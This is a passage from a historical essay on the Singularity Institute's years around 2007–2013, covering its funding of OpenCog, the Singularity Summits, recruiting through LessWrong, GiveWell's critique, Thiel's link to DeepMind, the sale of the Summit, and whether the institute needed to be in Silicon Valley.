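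The institute also counted Kurzweil as a board member from about 2007. Luke Muehlhauser, who later became its executive director, was not there at the time, but he concluded from the minutes that Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other. He thought that Kurzweil had attended one meeting at most, and that for most of his time "on" the board he did not know he was a member. Other sources suggest similar confusion. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, described Kurzweil as an advisor, but the Wikipedia copy from April 2011, six months later, still calls him a director. Kurzweil's presence on the board is therefore poor evidence that he helped to run the institute.

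### Outreach and interns

The institute also ran smaller programs, though their value is harder to establish than their dates. According to KurzweilAI's *Singularity Institute Blog Launched* (2007), the institute started a blog in May 2007 to share news about its research, papers, videos and events, and about AI and cognitive science. Reinhart's list of milestones also includes an introductory video and a series of interviews in 2007, and more interviews in 2008. These were cheap ways to reach people between Summits, and the institute could have run them from Atlanta.

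The summer intern program, which began in 2008, was more closely tied to the institute's location. A later announcement, *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns*, offered a summer in the Bay Area working on projects and learning alongside similar people, "with some possibility of staying on thereafter". The institute had said it was moving partly to find team members, and the program let it bring candidates to California and try them out.

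### OpenCog

The institute's most ambitious new program was OpenCog, an open-source project to build a general AI. It was led by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who ran the company Novamente. Goertzel says that the institute and Novamente "seed-funded" the project in 2008, starting from Novamente's software, and that he took the title of director of research while the institute was helping to fund it. But Emerson had already used that title for him in August 2007, when he announced that year's Summit. Goertzel writes that he never directed any research at the institute apart from OpenCog, and that talk of working in a more unified way never led to anything.

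According to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*, the institute began paying two programmers in January 2008, Gustavo Gama full-time and Joel Pitt part-time. Novamente mostly contributed staff. The project aimed to give researchers a common framework so that they would not each have to build an AI from scratch. One component stored knowledge in a form that different programs could share, and another scheduled those programs, such as the ones for learning or probabilistic reasoning. The project also had its own design for a complete general AI.

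Eleven students from around the world worked on OpenCog and a related project in the summer of 2008. Google paid them through Summer of Code, which funds students to write open-source software. They were not part of the institute's intern program. The institute seems to have been the formal participant, since a 2009 OpenCog blog post, carried on Open Hub, announced that Google had selected the institute "again".

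*OpenCog and GSoC* (2008), a post on Google's blog by someone from the project, describes what the students produced. Their software was useful, but none of it was close to a general AI. Filip Maric rewrote the core of a program that works out the grammar of English sentences, and his version found the best analysis faster. Another student moved much of the probabilistic reasoning system from private code into OpenCog. Two more worked on OpenBiomind, a sister project for analyzing biological data. One built an interface for biologists, and the other added a new learning method.

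The Summit also helped OpenCog a little. The project held a developers' meeting in Mountain View that October and credited interest from the Summit with raising attendance to 30. This is one of the few cases where one of the institute's new Bay Area activities clearly benefited another.

### OpenCog and the rule against risky projects

OpenCog was an odd project for the institute to fund, given its 2004 policy against starting risky projects without proof that they would do good. In April 2006 Emerson had repeated a version of that policy in the comments on Fight Aging!, writing that the institute would first find out whether Friendly AI could work and would build it only "if the research tells us that Friendly AI is predictably viable". Less than two years later, without any such result, the institute was paying programmers to work on OpenCog, whose stated long-term goal was to speed up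 the development of beneficial general AI.

Goertzel did not accept the reasoning behind the rule. He agreed that general AI might wipe out humanity, but he saw no good argument that this was likely, and he doubted that anyone could prove a practical AI safe. Proofs about real machines depend on our understanding of physics, which changes, and "safety" is too vague to turn into an exact mathematical goal. He also suspected that any AI able to think broadly on affordable computers would be partly unpredictable. He proposed building simple systems, such as artificial toddlers, and studying how they behave before deciding what to do next. He thought there would be time for this, because an AI was very unlikely to improve itself suddenly before it had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human.

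At the 2007 Summit, the writer and researcher J. Storrs Hall had argued that people would have more reason to trust AIs if outsiders could inspect their code, much as auditors inspect a company's books. But a project cannot take back code it has published, so if OpenCog had come close to working, anyone could have finished it without waiting for a proof of safety.

The institute's best defense for funding OpenCog is that the project was nowhere near dangerous in 2008 and that its stated plans included tools for AI safety. But that defense holds only if the project was unlikely to reach its goal soon, which is a strange reason to fund it. The institute may have acted partly to improve its reputation. Yudkowsky later cited OpenCog and Goertzel's appointment as examples of things the institute had done because people said they would make it more credible, and complained that little had changed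 as a result.

Goertzel set out his objections in 2010, after the institute had stopped treating OpenCog as part of its work, and he may have put them more sharply than he would have in 2008. He also says that the relationship "diminished substantially" when Emerson handed over the leadership, so backing OpenCog was probably more Emerson's decision than the researchers'. For about a year, the institute supported both a group trying to build a general AI and a group that thought nobody should build one yet.

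## After Emerson: later events and judgments

In early 2009, a few months after the San Jose Summit, Emerson handed the leadership of the institute to Michael Vassar, who became its president. Under Vassar the institute kept the conference and its best-known donor but gave up OpenCog.

Goertzel's role at the institute shrank gradually after it decided that OpenCog was outside its focus. He kept the title of director of research for a while, and the institute still used it when he spoke at the Summit in October 2009. A year later he was only an advisor, and he wrote that the institute's researchers were not attempting any practical work on general AI. This brought the institute back into line with its 2004 policy on risky projects. Goertzel was not bitter, and wrote that the institute had been "quite good to me, overall".

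The Summit moved to New York that October. According to Forbes (2009), more than 800 people came, and a weekend ticket cost $498, about ten times the price in 2007. The audience was larger than at either of the previous two Summits, so the event could draw a crowd outside Silicon Valley. The speakers included Thiel, the philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Wolfram, who had founded the search engine Wolfram Alpha. The institute's staff had a larger part in the program than in 2008. Yudkowsky spoke about cognitive biases and giant risks, and Anna Salamon, a research fellow, gave two talks, one on shaping the intelligence explosion. Reinhart found that the Summit made its first surplus in 2010.

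Thiel gave more under Vassar than he had under Emerson. In February 2011 the institute's staff put its income over the previous year at $500,000 to $700,000, of which Thiel had given $250,000, twice his recorded gift for 2007. He continued to give until 2015.

In November 2009 the institute discovered a theft of $118,803. Karnofsky (2012), writing as co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared this with the year's budget of $541,080 and called it "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls". He also complained that the institute had never properly explained the theft in public. Reinhart reported in 2011 that the institute was trying to recover the money through legal action. Neither connects the theft with Emerson, who had left months before it was discovered, or says when it began, so the theft is not evidence about his management.

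### Recruits from LessWrong

Yudkowsky finished his long series of essays on rationality in 2009, and the institute started LessWrong the same year. Muehlhauser later said that the institute's writing about technology had not attracted enough people who could think sensibly about the future. Yudkowsky therefore set out to gather a community interested in clear thinking, Muehlhauser said, and the institute returned to AI once he had one. Muehlhauser added that the earlier writing had brought in some useful people, including Edwin Evans, the largest donor listed in the 2004 bulletin.

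In late 2009 Salamon posted *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* on LessWrong. She wrote that 15 of the site's readers had spent the summer in a big house in Santa Clara, working on projects for the institute, and she invited more to come at any time of year. The institute would pay for room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no stipend. Fellows might write papers on decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose), improve LessWrong's wiki, or work on The Uncertain Future, a website for making probabilistic forecasts about technology. Nineteen people had written to Salamon by the time she answered one early applicant in the comments.

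Two people who had stayed at the house described it in the comments. A software developer from Sweden had spent five weeks of vacation there, then came back and looked for a programming job in the Bay Area, partly to earn money to donate. The other had been a summer intern, returned as a volunteer to write academic papers, and found talking to people at the house much more educational and motivating than following the same ideas online.

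The institute had reached these people through the internet, and the house let them turn their interest into work. But it could have rented a house more cheaply in many other places. The Swedish developer's job is a better argument for Silicon Valley in particular, since few other regions had so much well-paid work for programmers who wanted to stay near the institute and support it.

Vassar's staff also seem to have been better at recruiting than Yudkowsky was. Several commenters said his old page on what it would take to program a Friendly AI had made them think the institute wanted only geniuses and donors. Yudkowsky agreed that the page needed updating. He wrote that Salamon and others in "the Vassarian lineage" were "more effective cooperators than I am". The institute had started its intern program in Emerson's last year, but the house full of LessWrong readers came after he left.

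Reinhart's list for 2009 includes fellows' papers on arms control, machine ethics and AI forecasting, presented at two conferences on computing and philosophy. By early 2011 the program cost about $15,000 a month, and at least three people in it received $1,500 a month on top of room and board. The staff thought the program had almost paid for itself through donations, but they gave no figures.

### GiveWell's assessment

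Supporters had asked GiveWell several times what it thought of the institute. Holden Karnofsky gave a first answer in June 2010 in *Singularity Summit*, a post on GiveWell's blog. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject. But he did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. He had first learned about the subject from blogs and a conversation with Vassar, and planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

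In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the fellows program, and others at the institute. He told them that many impressive people were "loosely connected" with the institute, for example as Summit speakers, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out. He also saw few achievements that would impress an outsider, such as patents or publications outside philosophy. The staff replied that the institute had often changed direction, and that Yudkowsky's programming language Flare might have become impressive if he had not decided that it solved the wrong problem.

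Someone on LessWrong later objected that Murray could not speak for the institute and that none of its leaders had seen Karnofsky's notes before he published them. The second claim is doubtful because, according to the notes, chief operating officer Amy Willey sent comments and corrections.

When Karnofsky asked about endorsements, the staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as the two most important. But in his 2012 essay he wrote that he had found no public statement in which Thiel or Kurzweil agreed with the institute's specific views. From their talks at the Summits, he thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think that safety would come from transparency and strong institutions. He suggested that they might support the institute because of the Summit, or to encourage interest in ambitious technology. Thiel's 2007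 interview with Reason, in which he said he wanted to "hit the accelerator", fits this reading well.

Much of the essay was about AI itself. Karnofsky distinguished an "agent", which acts in the world to achieve a goal, from a "tool", which works out the best option and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route. He thought the institute had ignored the safer possibility of building tools. He put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if the institute ever switched on an agent it believed to be Friendly, because nobody could have tested the theory behind it first. He concluded that donors would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding their money.

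Other GiveWell staff agreed that they should not recommend the institute, but the detailed arguments were Karnofsky's own. Muehlhauser, who was executive director by then, read a draft and generally agreed that the institute either deserved the complaints, "especially re: past organizational competence", or had not clearly answered them. This was a damaging admission, but he did not say which past leaders he meant. Karnofsky had studied the institute mainly while Vassar led it, and he had a good impression of the leadership that followed. But his point about endorsements also applies to Emerson, who built the Summit's audience by inviting famous people whether or not they shared the institute's concerns.

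### DeepMind's first investor

The largest claim anyone makes for the Summit is that it helped DeepMind find its first major investor. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the London AI company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for more than $500 million.

The fullest account is by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby (2026), in *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis written with what its publisher calls "unprecedented access". As *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, on the blog Millicosm, retells it, Hassabis and Legg went to America to look for money. Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

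Hassabis tells it differently. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which relays a report in The New York Times, describes a party at Thiel's home. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting and knew that Thiel loved chess. He talked about the bishop and the knight, which have the same value but very different strengths. Thiel agreed to see the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. The article does not mention Yudkowsky or the Summit.

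The two accounts are compatible. Thiel had given a party on the eve of the 2007 Summit, so the party in Hassabis's story may also have been for a Summit, and Yudkowsky may have made the introduction there. But Hassabis's year of preparation suggests that he already had Thiel in mind and might have reached him some other way. The introduction alone also did not secure the investment. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, says that Luke Nosek of Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, championed DeepMind when most people saw AI as a dead end. Tallinn also invested, but he has said he joined only in later rounds.

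Emerson's part in this was indirect. Thiel invested in 2010, more than a year after Emerson had left, and that year's Summit took place under Vassar. Emerson had helped make the Summit an annual event that people like Legg and Hassabis would cross an ocean to attend, and had helped make Thiel a donor who knew Yudkowsky. Legg also knew Yudkowsky's work from the internet. Karnofsky mentions that Legg had commented on *Dreams of Friendliness*, a 2008 blog post in which Yudkowsky explained why an AI that only answers questions would still need goals. Legg could have written to Yudkowsky to ask for an introduction without a conference.

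Silicon Valley mattered more directly, because Thiel lived there and believed in it. Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel had never before invested outside the United States, and perhaps not outside the West Coast. He said Thiel thought Silicon Valley's power was "sort of mythical", so the founders had to persuade him there were good reasons to be in London.

The investment was not clearly a success for the institute, which may have helped to fund the kind of project it was warning people about. DeepMind was trying to build general AI, and the institute's researchers thought that nobody should do so before solving the problem of safety.

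### The sale of the Summit and the turn to research

On December 6, 2012, Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit from the institute, along with the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org (Singularity University, 2012). Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000, and that the institute would use the money from the sale for technical research. It was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

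The institute had to find a new name, and it announced the change to MIRI in January 2013. It explained that researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". It had also handed its rationality training to a new group, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and now promised "a singular focus on research". A month later, in *Welcome to Intelligence.org*, it described the change as a shift from "movement-building" to technical research.

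The Summit had been the most visible result of the Emerson years, and the institute sold it while it was popular and roughly paying for itself. The sale makes sense if the conference had already brought in the donors and attention the institute wanted from it. Karnofsky had also complained in May that the staff published little and spent most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. Giving up the Summit and the rationality training addressed some of this criticism by leaving them with fewer distractions.

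### Whether the institute needed Silicon Valley

When Reinhart suggested in 2011 that the institute move somewhere cheaper, the research fellow Carl Shulman immediately objected. In the discussion of Reinhart's figures, *SIAI Fundraising*, Shulman answered that staff had to organize the Summits and meet collaborators, donors, board members and journalists in the United States, and that flights and jet lag would cancel out the savings. These are good reasons to stay in the country but weaker reasons to stay in California, since the institute could have met most of these needs from New York or even Atlanta.

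In 2013, a LessWrong commenter made a stronger case for leaving. The commenter argued that the institute did no software development or direct computer science research, and that its main products were essays, a few papers and the Summit. Most of its staff were not computer professionals. Its money came from a few large donors, above all Thiel, and they would presumably keep giving wherever it was based. Gwern Branwen, a writer and longtime contributor to the site, replied that no other place had so many potential donors, critics and employees who cared about these subjects. Branwen added that donors like to meet the people they fund, and suspected that the institute would never have won Thiel's support if it had stayed in Atlanta.

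Both sides used other organizations as evidence, and neither example is very good. Branwen pointed to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. It had moved from Florida to San Francisco several years earlier and began receiving gifts of millions of dollars within a year or two. But Wikipedia was already one of the most visited websites in the world, and might have attracted such gifts in Florida. The other commenter wrongly said that Facebook had stayed in Massachusetts until 2011. It moved to Palo Alto in 2004, the year Thiel invested in it.

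The institute's own donors are better evidence. Evans gave when the institute was in Atlanta and again in 2011, which suggests that the ideas mattered more to him than the location. Tallinn came from Estonia, which also supports the commenter's view that rich people can travel. But his visit supports Branwen's view too. According to the institute's staff, Tallinn spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found no one, and became a donor. He could not have tested the ideas so quickly in a place where fewer people had an opinion about them.

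Hassabis's account suggests that Thiel strongly preferred Silicon Valley, at least for companies. Thiel seems to have been less particular about charities, since his much larger pledge in 2006 went to the Methuselah Foundation, based in Virginia. Branwen was probably right that living near Thiel helped the institute, but "never" is too strong.

The commenter's point about the work was fair for the institute in 2011 but soon became outdated. An organization that wants to hire mathematicians and computer scientists has more reason to be near Stanford and Berkeley than one that mainly publishes essays.

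Later the institute became a reason for people to move to the Bay Area. *Location Discussion Takeaways*, a LessWrong post from November 2020, reports that Oliver Habryka, who had relaunched LessWrong, first came because MIRI and CFAR were there, and that a colleague probably did too. Habryka would probably not have relaunched the site if he and this colleague had not known each other socially. He and the post's author had each worked for four organizations in the same community, which was possible only because so many of its members lived in one region. A commenter on the post was doing research "made possible by the concentration of people in the Bay" and would not necessarily have followed MIRI if it had left.

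These are only a few cases, and they came from people deciding whether to leave, who had reason to list what they would lose. They also don't show how much Silicon Valley itself contributed. Habryka moved to be near MIRI and CFAR, and might have moved to Boston if they had been there.

MIRI, by then in Berkeley, considered leaving around the same time. The favorites were Bellingham, Washington, and Peekskill, New York. In the comments on *MIRI location optimization and related topics discussion* (2021), someone from the foundation Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, warned that both towns were too far from major cities, which would make it harder to hire people, especially those whose partners also needed jobs. MIRI decided to stay, mainly because it was unsure of its strategy and did not want to pay for a large move based on a guess about its future. It expected some of its staff to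 live and work elsewhere.
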